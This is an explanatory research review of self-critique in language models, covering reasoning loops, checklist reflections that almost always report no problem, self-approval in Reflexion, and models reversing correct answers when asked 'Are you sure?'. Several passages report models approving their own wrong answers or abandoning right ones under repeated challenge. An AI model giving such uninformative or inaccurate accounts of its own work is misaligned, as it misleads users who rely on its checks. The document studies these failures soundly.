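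Huang's two models are instruction-tuned, and such models almost never fell into statement loops on LoopBench. The three Qwen2.5 models did so on fewer than 1% of problems and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2.9%. With Huang's checklist, the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct looped in 23% of runs, on tasks not chosen for their tendency to cause loops. Huang may have counted loops differently, but the contrast is another reason to suspect that the checklist contributed to the looping.

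In the LoopBench study, Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between model size and looping, whereas in the AIME study, Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in a family loop less. Splitting the LoopBench results by model family and type of loop removes much of this conflict.

| Reasoning model | Numerical loops (%) | Statement loops (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1 | 44.9 | 62.0 |
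| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1 | 37.1 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0 | 36.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 10.4 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0 | 5.4 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4 | 4.3 | 30.7 |

In both families, statement loops become less common as the models grow. In the Qwen3 family, numerical loops become more common, so the total rate barely changes. Differences between families are larger than differences within them. Qwen3-8B had about half the total rate of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which is four times as large, so how a model was trained seems to matter more than its size.

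A larger model won't necessarily avoid loops either. In *SEER*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine reasoning models on programming problems, including the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-397B. (Kerui Huang is not the author of the pilot.) Of the 3,298 outputs that hit the token limit, 2,848, or 86%, met the 30-by-20 definition of a loop. On one set of 164 problems, Qwen3.5-397B hit the limit 19 times, while the smaller Qwen3.5-122B hit it only 4 times.

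### Loops in output shaped like a checklist

None of these studies asked a model to fill in a checklist. Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026) come closer in *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, although their models judged someone else's work. The researchers trained three small models, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, to review short stories of 4,000 to 8,000 words against 14 criteria. One version of each model wrote only the final scores and comments. Another first wrote long notes on every criterion, in the style of a reviewer thinking aloud.

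The versions without notes completed almost every report. The versions with notes completed only 86% to 91%, mainly because of loops, which appeared in the notes of 3,551 of the 4,007 failures. Most loops repeated a complete, sensible remark, such as a quotation with a comment on it, and very few were meaningless stutters. In one case, the model wrote 688 times that a passage used time compression well but did not make clear how much time had passed.

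About 96% of the loops occurred in three of the 14 criteria, all of which call for a list. The worst was pacing, which required the model to list every scene that compresses or stretches time and judge whether each one works. This resembles a self-critique checklist, where the model also applies the same short test to one item after another.

Asking for a list isn't enough on its own to cause a loop. The instructions for five other criteria also asked for lists, for example of characters or clichés, and those criteria rarely produced loops. This may be because some lists have an obvious end. A story has only so many characters, but a reviewer can always find another moment where time speeds up or slows down. If so, an instruction to keep checking "every few steps", with no stated end, is more likely to cause a loop than one with a clear end.

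The models did not simply copy the loops from their training data, since only 4 of the 237,271 training examples were as repetitive as the typical failed output. When two different models looped on the same story, they usually looped on the same criterion, and did so more often than chance would predict. This suggests that the task itself helps cause the loops.

Liu and colleagues also measured how loops become harder to escape. Early in a loop, even the least certain token in each cycle had a typical probability of 0.39, so the model could easily have written something else. In later cycles, this probability rose to 0.92. At first, 23 of 29 loops still had a realistic way out, but by the end none did.

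### How a request to check could start a loop

Together, these findings suggest how a checklist might cause loops in a model that rarely loops otherwise. The explanation below is an inference, because none of these experiments tested it directly.

In Pipis and colleagues' explanation, looping requires a hard next step and an easy action that leads back to the same place. They suggest that instruction-tuned models loop less because their training text contains little backtracking or restating, so the easy action is rarely available. A request to re-check makes it available, because "Is this correct?" is a natural thing to write after being told to verify, and restating the answer only requires copying an earlier line. The text then looks much as it did before, with an answer and an instruction to check it.

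Finding a real mistake is harder. In the theatre example, the model would have to pick out the formula from everything else that might be wrong. If there is no mistake, the only useful thing left to do is stop, but an instruction to check at regular intervals does not encourage stopping.

Growing confidence would then turn a few needless checks into a loop. If the model had a constant 30% chance of stopping after each check, it would continue past 24 checks only about once in 5,000 runs, and loops of dozens or hundreds of repetitions would almost never happen. Such loops are plausible only if the chance of stopping falls as the model repeats itself, as the measurements of hardening suggest.

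The difference between Huang's two models fits this account. Llama mostly did not follow the requested format and wrote its own short checklist after every observation, rather than every three steps. It therefore checked more often than Qwen, and also looped more often. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak support. The theory also has a gap, because the proposition is about what a model learns in training, whereas Huang's checklist only changed the prompt.

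### Partial remedies

The usual advice for loops is to raise the temperature. A temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the earlier example, the easy action had a probability of 0.3 and each of the five alternatives had a probability of 0.14. If temperature acted on whole steps rather than single tokens, the model would choose the easy action every time at temperature 0, 90% of the time at 0.2, 42% at 0.6 and 30% at 1.

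The experiments show a similar decline in looping at higher temperatures. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell into statement loops on 61% of LoopBench problems at a temperature of 0.1, 45% at 0.6 and 4% at 1.0, although other sampling settings changed too. Numerical loops declined less, from 31% to 15%. In a test on 200 stories, Liu and colleagues cut the loop rate of their 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 14.5% at temperature 0 to 4.5% at 1.0.

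In the story test, however, a higher temperature fixed 25 reports that had looped but spoiled 5 that had been fine, and the scores agreed slightly less well with the reference scores. It also does not remove the underlying weakness. In a version of the graph task where the training walks sometimes tried wrong branches, the network's walks at temperature 1 were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. Huang's models were already running at a temperature of 0.6, so a moderate temperature does not prevent loops.

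Another approach is to detect loops early. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to score each sentence by how closely the model's internal activity resembled its activity in a loop. Their program keeps a running total of how far the scores exceed their normal level, and flags a loop if the total stays high for several sentences. Across eight reasoning models, it caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the wording began to repeat, typically more than 1,000 tokens in advance.

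It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal outputs. When loops are rare, most of its alarms would be false. For example, if 50 outputs in 1,000 would loop, and the detector catches 74% of loops with a false-alarm rate of 28%, it would flag 37 loops and 266 normal outputs, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct. The method also needs access to the model's internal activity, which commercial services don't normally provide.

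To get the model out of a loop after an alarm, Duan and colleagues inserted a sentence telling it to conclude and give its answer. When they did this after a few repetitions, 58–82% of statement loops ended within 4,000 tokens, depending on the model. When they acted on the early alarm, the range rose to 66–88%. A loop counted as ended if the model finished its reasoning, whether or not its answer was right.

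Changing the prompt is easier but less dependable. Huang and colleagues found that asking reasoning models to be concise had a limited effect that varied widely between models. Liu and colleagues blocked a hedging phrase that often appeared in the loops they studied, but the loop rate fell only from 14.5% to 13%.

Further training appears to work best, because it addresses the learning errors themselves. When Pipis and colleagues made the training walks in the second graph task slightly favour unexplored branches, the network stopped revisiting branches at temperature 0. Huang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solve each programming problem several times, then trained it on the shortest correct solutions. This cut its loops by up to 96.8%. Further training takes far more work than adding a few lines to a prompt, and it requires a model whose weights the user can change.

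## Reflections that always report no problem

In most of the reflections in Huang's pilot, the model filled in the checklist, found nothing wrong and carried on with the task without looping. Of 100 reflection blocks from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct that Huang audited, 90 were formulaic, 8 were substantive and 2 were neither.

### What the audit counted

In a typical block, the model writes one line for each checklist item: it has computed the intermediate result, nothing contradicts an earlier step, there are no unsupported assumptions, the work is on track, and it will continue. The wording barely changes from run to run. It includes no number, fact or step from the problem, so in the theatre task the same block would fit equally well after the wrong count of 190 seats or the right count of 210.

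The share of formulaic reflections ranged from 70% on AIME to 100% on ALFRED, FinQA and QASPER. The table converts Huang's percentages to counts. The last column gives Qwen's direct-answering score from the later main experiment, as a rough guide to how hard each set was.

| Problem set | Blocks | Substantive | Formulaic | Direct score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 20 | 5 | 14 | 4 |
| SWE-bench Lite | 21 | 2 | 18 | 0 |
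| ProofWriter | 20 | 1 | 19 | 78 |
| ALFRED | 19 | 0 | 19 | 1.6 |
| FinQA | 10 | 0 | 10 | 82 |
| QASPER | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10.3 |

Qwen averaged 1.7 blocks in each of its 60 checklist runs, so the audit must have covered all or nearly all of them.

A block counted as substantive if it identified a genuine issue or led to a change of course. Huang doesn't say whether a person or a model applied this definition, or whether anybody checked the labels. A second reader would probably agree about most of the 90, because the typical block is so plainly empty. The other ten are less certain, because somebody had to decide what counts as a genuine issue.

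Other researchers define reflection more loosely, because they want to find it rather than judge its quality. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counts a step as a reflection if it explicitly refers to the model's own reasoning and checks, criticises or reconsiders it. *FoE* (2026) counts any continuous passage of explicit self-verification or self-doubt, such as checking a derivation or questioning an assumption. Qwen's stock block would probably qualify under both, since it comments on earlier steps and on assumptions. A model can therefore produce many reflections by these definitions without ever finding a mistake.

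A formulaic block can be correct, because "no problem" is the right report when the work so far has no errors. Qwen's ALFRED plans included most of the required actions, so there may have been few problems to report. That explanation is less plausible on AIME, where 14 of Qwen's 20 blocks were formulaic even though it got all ten problems wrong with the checklist. Some of the errors may have come after the last block, but probably not all of them.

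The audit left out Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which wrote no proper reflection block in 51 of its 60 runs. Huang describes the short checklists it wrote instead as identical boilerplate, but doesn't say how many there were.

Those checklists probably explain Llama's recorded average of 2.5 reflections per run. If all 150 reflections had been proper blocks, the nine runs with proper blocks would have averaged about 17 each, which is implausible unless those runs were looping.

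The Llama results are a poor test of the five-point checklist because the model rarely filled it in. They do show a practical weakness of inline self-critique, which is that nothing outside the model ensures it carries out the check specified in the prompt.

### Why a fixed verdict carries no information

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 tasks right and reports no problem after 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Those reports follow 54 right answers and 36 wrong ones. Of those 90 answers, 60% are right, which is what the user would have expected without the reports.

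Bayes' rule gives the general version. The odds that an answer is right, given the report, are

P(right) / P(wrong) × P(report | right) / P(report | wrong).

The second fraction measures how much a clean report should change the odds that the answer is right. Here it is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the odds stay at 60 to 40. If the model passed 90% of its right answers and only 30% of its wrong ones, the fraction would be 3. Out of 100 answers, 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones would then get clean reports, so confidence in an answer that passed should rise from 60% to 82%.

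A model that seldom objects to its own answers could still raise useful objections, but its reports of no problem would add little confidence. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right and the model objects to ten, about the rate at which Qwen's blocks departed from the template, and all ten are wrong. A user could then trust every objection. But 30 of the 90 answers that passed would still be wrong, so a report of no problem would raise the user's confidence only from 60% to 67%.

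Huang didn't sort the blocks by whether the reasoning before them was right, so the two rates that the rule needs can't be calculated from the audit. The audit does show that a formulaic block gives the model nothing specific to correct. Measuring how well such a block predicts whether the answer is right would take an experiment that records both the block's verdict and the answer's actual correctness.

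### Reflexion without any retries

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) reports such an experiment on much smaller instruction-tuned models from the same family as Huang's Qwen. It included a version of Reflexion with no answer key or test results to show when an attempt had failed. After each attempt, a program prompted the model to judge its final answer CORRECT or INCORRECT, with one sentence of reasoning. The model reflected and tried again only if it had replied INCORRECT.

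Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct replied CORRECT every time it checked an answer, on 150 school maths problems from GSM8K and 150 competition problems from MATH-500. It therefore never reflected or retried, though 39 of its GSM8K answers and 81 of its MATH-500 answers were wrong. Because it approved 100% of right answers and 100% of wrong ones, Bayes' rule implies that its approval gave no evidence that an answer was right.

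The grading program could find no final answer in 24 of the MATH-500 responses (16%), mostly because the model had run out of tokens before reaching one. The model approved these too when asked whether its final answer was correct.

Reflexion on this model amounted to a single chain of thought followed by a reflection that always reported no problem. It scored 74.0% on GSM8K and 46.0% on MATH-500, close to the 72.0% and 47.3% of plain chain of thought. It also looked efficient next to other methods because it used so few tokens. Mirzaei found the reason by recording how often the retry step ran, and recommends that anyone testing such a method do the same. A modified version that forced three rounds of reflection regardless of the verdict scored 71.3% on GSM8K and 43.3% on MATH-500.

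By contrast, the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family approved its first answer on 77% of GSM8K questions but only 31% of MATH-500 questions. It therefore rejected about 103 of its 150 MATH-500 answers, although it got only 58 wrong with plain chain of thought. If its first attempts under Reflexion were about as accurate, at least 45 of the answers it rejected were right. So a model that often rejects its own answers isn't necessarily a good judge of them either. Mirzaei also cautions that a differently worded reflection question might have led the smaller model to reject more answers.

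Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, describe a model that approved a wrong answer to a problem and rejected the right answer to the same problem. They trained the 7-billion-parameter maths model on 50,000 critiques, mostly of solutions by people or other models, and then had it critique its own solutions. One question asked how many pairings of a bowl and a glass are possible with four bowls in different colours and four glasses in the same colours. The answer is 16. In one case, the model assumed that the colours had to match, answered 1 and approved its reasoning. In another, it answered 16 and marked that as incorrect.

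In one version of the self-critique, the model solves the problem, criticises the solution and corrects it in a single pass, which is close to inline checking. At a temperature of 0.1, this version scored 77.2% on the MATH test, while answering directly scored 78.8%. A version with a separate critique step scored 77.9%. Across three temperatures and two tests, the two versions scored below direct answering in ten of twelve comparisons and slightly above it in the other two.

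### Reflections that repeat the original reasoning

Some reflections discuss the actual problem and still add nothing. Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MAR*, found many of these when they repeated the original Reflexion experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An evaluator had already judged the attempt a failure, so the model couldn't report that all was well, but it often restated the faulty reasoning, defended it with more faulty reasoning or suggested a superficial edit. On programming problems, it sometimes repeated the same off-by-one error, the kind that loses a row of seats in the theatre task.

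The researchers base this on their logs and give no counts, so it's unclear how common such reflections were. Not every reflection can have been like this, because Reflexion still raised GPT-3.5's score on 100 hard HotpotQA questions from 32% to 44% over five trials. Restating the reasoning was also sometimes justified. The HotpotQA scorer required an exact match, so the model was sometimes told to find a mistake in a correct answer that had been rejected over a detail such as punctuation or a synonym.

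Reasoning models confirm their own work without being asked. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) defines a "self-affirmation reflection" as a redundant step that affirms what the model has already written, usually after correct reasoning. Many begin with "Wait, let me double-check" and end with "that's correct". To find them, the researchers had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the model in Huang's audit, classify each step in 500 maths solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. It was right 80.6% of the time on a set they had labelled by hand. Most of its mistakes were on reflections that affirmed an earlier conclusion just by repeating it.

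When the researchers had the model continue several times from the point just before one of these reflections, it tended to double-check in some runs and move on with the solution in others. The first word of a self-affirmation reflection, often "Wait", also had a lower probability on average than the first word of other reflections. So the researchers blocked "wait" whenever its probability fell below a threshold. Across five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this shortened outputs by 8% to 19% with almost no change in accuracy.

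That suggests that much of the checking contributed nothing to the answer. But the filter is crude because it blocks any hesitant "wait", including some that would have led to a useful check. The researchers argue that the model can still begin a necessary reflection with another word.

Self-affirmation also follows incorrect work. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to count the ways to arrange three maths books and five English books on a shelf if each subject must stay together. At one point, it multiplies 6 × 3! × 5!, gets 4,320 and writes that this is correct. The two groups can go in only two orders, so the calculation should be 2 × 3! × 5!, which is 1,440.

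Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, measured how often models repeat a mistake after reflecting on it. They had eight models, including Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy an existing question.

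Of the 256 first attempts, 59 passed. After each failure, the model explained what had gone wrong, wrote advice for itself and tried again with that advice in the prompt. The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%, but of the 567 second attempts that failed, 484 (85.4%) failed in the same way as the first attempt.

Much of that repetition would have happened by chance, because a few types of failure, such as reworking a known question, were very common. If the failed second attempts had been drawn at random from the same mix of failures, 74.7% would have matched the original type. The actual rate was about 11 percentage points higher.

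The reflections account for only part of the higher pass rate. Having the models replace the failed questions without any advice worked about as well as giving them two of the three kinds of written advice. Only a written explanation of the failure did better. Models marketed for their reasoning ability had no advantage over the rest.

In one case, o4-mini wrote that it must not copy from the test, then chose a riddle about spreading lily pads on the grounds that it wasn't part of the test, although it is one of the test's standard questions. On the second attempt, the model again had the rule available, but it chose the same riddle and gave the same incorrect justification.

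These models had more help than inline self-critique provides, because a program told them which questions had failed. The verdicts came from three of the eight language models being tested, which is a weakness, and they agreed only moderately with human raters on a sample of questions.

### Why AIME produced more objections

AIME accounts for a fifth of the blocks in Huang's audit but five of the eight substantive ones. If the eight had been distributed at random, the chance of AIME getting at least five would be under 1%. This overstates the evidence somewhat, because AIME was singled out after comparing all six sets, and its 20 blocks came from only ten runs. Still, Qwen clearly could depart from the template, though doing so didn't produce a correct answer on any of the ten problems.

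Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Qwen had a low direct score on AIME, but it also did very badly on ALFRED and QASPER, where none of the 29 blocks was substantive.

Whether the model can test its intermediate results may matter more. In a competition problem, it can put a value back into an equation or count a small case, and any mismatch appears in its own text. No similar calculation can show whether a passage in a scientific paper answers a question. FinQA does involve calculations, but Qwen got 82% of those problems right in the main experiment, so there were probably few errors to find.

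Substantive reflections may therefore need both a mistake and a practical way to expose it. The ProofWriter results fit this explanation less well. Each step applies a stated rule, which the model could test. Qwen got seven of the ten problems wrong in the pilot, but only one of its 20 blocks was substantive. However, Qwen scored 78% on ProofWriter in the main experiment, so the pilot may have exaggerated the number of mistakes. With only six problem sets and eight substantive blocks, many explanations would fit the data.

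Mirzaei's results allow a cleaner comparison because both problem sets are mathematics, with results that a model can recalculate. The 3-billion-parameter model rejected 23% of its first answers on the easier set and 69% on the harder one, so harder problems do seem to prompt more objections when the type of task stays roughly the same. The 1.5-billion-parameter model approved all its answers on both sets, even though it got more than half of the harder problems wrong.

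## Answers that do not change after reflection

In Huang's pilot, reflection changed the answer in one of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's 60 checklist runs (2%, 95% Wilson interval 0.3% to 8.9%), replacing one wrong answer with another. It changed none of the answers in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's 60 runs (interval 0% to 6.0%). Almost all the reflection was therefore confirmatory, meaning that it left the answer unchanged, whether right or wrong.

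Reflection also never turned a right answer into a wrong one, so that can't explain the checklist version's low scores. If the drop on AIME was more than chance, the checklist must have caused it in some other way, such as by making the model's first answer worse.

Huang doesn't explain how the changes were identified. A count of changed answers can miss useful corrections, because a reflection block often comes before the model has given any answer. In the theatre task, the model could correct the seat count from 190 to 210 before working out the takings, and no answer would have changed. Such corrections were probably rare, though, given how few blocks in the audit were substantive.

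### How fixes and breaks add up

Whether reflection raises accuracy depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before reflection. The fix rate *f* is the share of wrong answers that reflection makes right, and the break rate *b* is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. The accuracy afterwards is

*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

The first term is the share of answers that were right and stay right, and the second is the share that were wrong and that reflection corrects. Subtracting *a* gives a change in accuracy of (1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*, so reflection helps only if *f*/*b* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*).

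Suppose reflection fixes 20% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones, so the fix rate is four times the break rate. A weak model that gets 80 of 200 questions right would gain 24 right answers and lose 4, raising its accuracy from 40% to 50%. A strong model that gets 180 right would gain only 4 and lose 9, lowering its accuracy from 90% to 87.5%. To avoid losing accuracy, the weak model needs a fix rate at least two-thirds of its break rate, while the strong model needs one at least nine times its break rate.

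At these rates, the break-even accuracy is *f*/(*f* + *b*), or 80%. If the rates stayed the same from round to round, repeated reflection would move both models' accuracy towards 80%, raising one and lowering the other.

A strong model may also have a lower fix rate, because the mistakes it still makes are harder to repair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. The comparison involves only a few models, but if the pattern holds, the break-even condition would be even harder for strong models to meet.

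Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, derive the same condition and extend it to a model that revises only the answers it is unsure about. The model must then select wrong answers for revision more often than right ones, by a factor of at least *ab*/((1 − *a*)*f*). The strong model above needs a factor of at least 2.25. It loses accuracy because, without selection, its factor is only 1.

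Published rates often use other denominators. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), for example, divides both fixes and breaks by the total number of answers. By that measure, the strong model's reflection would fix 2% of answers and break 4.5%, even though it fixes wrong answers at four times the rate at which it breaks right ones.

### Reasoning models mostly confirm their first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how much reasoning models gain from their unprompted reflection. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight open reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model then marked every line that stated a possible final answer. Four people checked 426 of these answers and judged that about 94% had been extracted correctly.

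Kang and colleagues count the text between one stated answer and the next as a reflection. Over 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, and in most cases under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The table compares the accuracy of each model's first and final answers, averaged over the five problem sets. The last column shows the gain as a share of wrong first answers.

| Model | First answer (%) | Final answer (%) | Net share of errors removed (%) |
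|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5 | 64.4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3 | 65.1 | 7 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8 | 81.2 | 11 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3 | 82.4 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8 | 81.4 | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2 | 84.7 | 19 |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 14 |

The gains are small, at roughly 1.4 to 3.5 points, but the "under 2%" figure can make them look smaller than they are because it is a share of all reflections, most of which follow an answer that is already right. At least 19% of Qwen3-8B's wrong first answers must have ended up right, and the true share is higher if the model also changed some right answers to wrong ones.

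Some of the gain may come from measurement error. The gain averages 6.0 points on Olympiad Bench and 3.8 on MATH-500, where many answers are formulas, but only 0.6 on AIME 2024, where every answer is a whole number. Formulas are harder to extract correctly than whole numbers. If the extractor misread a correct first answer, the same answer stated more clearly later would look like a correction. This is a conjecture, and the models may have corrected more mistakes on Olympiad Bench and MATH-500.

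The models did not reflect most on the problems they found hardest. Magistral-Small-2506 stated an answer 9.3 times per response on MATH-500, which it found easy, and 3.9 times on the harder AIME 2024. Kang and colleagues conclude that the amount of reflection is poorly matched to difficulty, and they propose stopping the model once it has stated an answer.

These results don't cover checks made before the first answer, which Kang and colleagues count as ordinary reasoning. Inline self-critique is supposed to catch mistakes at that stage, so the study is better evidence about re-checking a finished answer than about checking along the way.

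### What models learn from examples of reflection

If reflection rarely changes an answer, it is puzzling that models trained on long, reflective solutions do so well. To find out why, Kang and colleagues trained models on solutions with different amounts of reflection. They took correct solutions in which the right answer appeared more than six times and cut each one after its first, second or later stated answer, up to the sixth. The model that had written the solution then finished it from the cut. The six resulting training sets drew on the same pool of problems and each contained 28 million tokens, so the set with the most reflection held only about half as many problems as the set with the least.

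The researchers trained two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each set. When Qwen3-8B wrote the solutions, models trained on the most reflective set scored an average of 4.05 points higher than those trained on the least reflective set. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later reflection for 0.3. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions, better first answers accounted for 2.65 points and later reflection for 1.15.

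One hypothesis, from Kang and colleagues, is that repeated checking shows the model several routes to the same answer, which helps it solve new problems on the first try.

Most of those training examples showed a model confirming a right answer, so they may not have fairly tested whether reflection can be taught. For a second experiment, the researchers used about 6,000 problems, each with one solution that corrected a wrong answer along the way and another that only confirmed a right one. They varied the share of correcting solutions in the training data from none to all. The trained models' chance of following a wrong answer with a right one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen. Qwen's chance was lowest when every training example included a correction.

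Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving practice problems correctly, also improved first answers more than it increased the benefit of later reflection. In two models compared before and after this training, first answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the benefit of reflection grew by 0.3 and 0.1 points.

### When identical scores hide changes

Asking a model for criticism in a separate request can also leave its score unchanged. Mirzaei used Self-Refine to have Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters criticise and rewrite their solutions three times. In five of six settings, the final score was identical to that of a single chain of thought. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 88.7% on GSM8K and 66.7% on MATH-500 with both methods. The exception was the 3-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, which scored 58.7% with Self-Refine and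 61.3% without it.

Equal totals don't prove that no answers changed, because corrections and new errors could cancel out. But they would have to cancel exactly in five settings. If ten answers per setting had switched between right and wrong, with either direction equally likely, five or more exact ties would occur in only about one in 230 experiments. With two switches per setting, they would occur in about one in nine. The most likely explanation is that very few answers changed.

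A scoring mistake is another possibility. Mirzaei found one in a different method, where the model generates eight solutions and picks the best. The program had scored the most common answer instead of the model's pick, and Mirzaei's clue was that two sets of scores matched to the decimal place. A program that scored Self-Refine's first drafts would produce similar matches here, although nothing in the paper shows that this happened. Mirzaei doesn't report how many individual answers changed, but released all the generated text, so anyone could count them.

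Changes in formatting can also hide that answers stayed the same. Suppose 20 of 100 first responses are cut off before the answer, and a request to review them produces an answer in all 20, of which 15 are right. Accuracy rises by 15 points, though no answer changed. Chen and colleagues separate such effects from real changes by first looking only at questions where the scoring program could read both answers. They then count the right answers that became readable separately from those that stopped being readable.

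One study tested Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-4, asking each to review its answer up to twice in separate requests. In the 12 combinations of model and task where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, formatting had a larger overall effect than real changes to the answers. It could also reverse the result. Reviewing appeared to harm accuracy when the prompts often led to cut-off revisions, but appeared to help when better prompts left most of the remaining failures in the first answers. In both cases, the answers that were readable before and after review barely changed.

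Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Reviewing had no net effect on readable answers in any of the five combinations tested, although it appeared to raise accuracy by as much as 27.5 points. These tests had less statistical power, and a net effect of zero could still mean that the models corrected some answers and made an equal number of correct ones wrong. The smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, changed their answers far more often, frequently for the worse.

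Looking only at readable answers could bias the result, because the review affects which answers are readable. To check for this, the researchers took the reasoning the models had already written and forced each model to state an answer in a fixed format. This removed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent effect and the effect on readable answers. Formatting therefore seems to explain most, but not all, of the gap.

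### Right answers made wrong

Some models have the opposite problem and abandon correct answers. The best-known early evidence comes from Jie Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again, with no outside information about whether the first answer was right. The models are now obsolete, but the pattern of changes is still informative.

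After two rounds of reflection on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its original answer 74.7% of the time. About a quarter of its answers changed, but accuracy fell only slightly, from 75.9% to 74.7%. Right answers that became wrong outnumbered wrong answers that became right by 1.2% of all questions.

On CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of reviewing its own answers. It must have changed at least about half of its right answers to wrong ones. The researchers suggest that the wrong options are often plausible, so a request to find problems can push the model towards one of them. The accuracy of Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023, fell from 62% to 36.5% on GSM8K after two rounds.

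GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose to 89.7% when an answer key stopped the process as soon as the answer was right. The key kept the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, so even poor revisions could not lower the score. GPT-3.5 fixed about 57% of its errors this way, but random guessing would have fixed half, because each question has five options and two guesses would cover two of the four that remain.

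In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 3,270 yes-or-no questions. After each answer, they prompted the model with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." The table shows six of the nine models. The fix rates are calculated from the published accuracies and break rates, using the formula above.

| Model | Accuracy before → after (%) | Break rate (%) | Fix rate (%) | *f*/*b* needed | *f*/*b* achieved |
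|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.7 → 78.1 | 7.9 | 23 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 84.1 → 79.2 | 11.3 | 29 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| o1-preview | 83.6 → 78.7 | 13.2 | 37 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.2 → 69.0 | 28.5 | 60 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.6 → 62.5 | 34.0 | 52 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 → 49.2 | 58.8 | 68 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

Accuracy fell for all nine models. All except Llama-2-7B were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so their revisions contained some useful information. But these eight models started with so many more right answers than wrong ones that they still spoiled more answers than they fixed. A high fix rate in the table can also be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B fixed 68% of its errors mainly because it reversed most of its answers, and reversing a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question always makes it right.

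Zhang and colleagues also repeated the challenge over ten rounds. GPT-3.5-turbo changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions. If it had tossed a coin each round, it would have done so on fewer than a fifth of them. The model was evidently responding to the repeated challenge, since the question had not changed.

Newer models don't always behave like this. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested models including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. On the tasks with the largest gains, reflection removed an average of 66% of the errors and changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. On two much harder tests, BIG-Bench Extra Hard and Humanity's Last Exam, that share reached 13.25%. The break rate, which is the share of initially right answers that became wrong, was higher still. If a model had started with half its answers right, for example, its break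 rate would be 26.5%.

Rewriting can also break programs. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* applied Self-Refine to programming problems from LiveCodeBench and found that it did not reliably improve the results, partly because rewriting introduced new errors. Similarly, in the earlier Rust experiment, GPT-4 kept editing programs that already worked.

A reasoning model can also produce the right answer partway through a response and finish with a wrong one, which Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) call answer drift in *Know When to Stop*. They studied Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-4B, a small reasoning model, on competition mathematics. Phrases that signaled a change of approach were more than four times as common in its wrong responses as in its right ones. Changing approach may have caused some of the failures, but hard problems would also lead to more changes of approach and more wrong answers.

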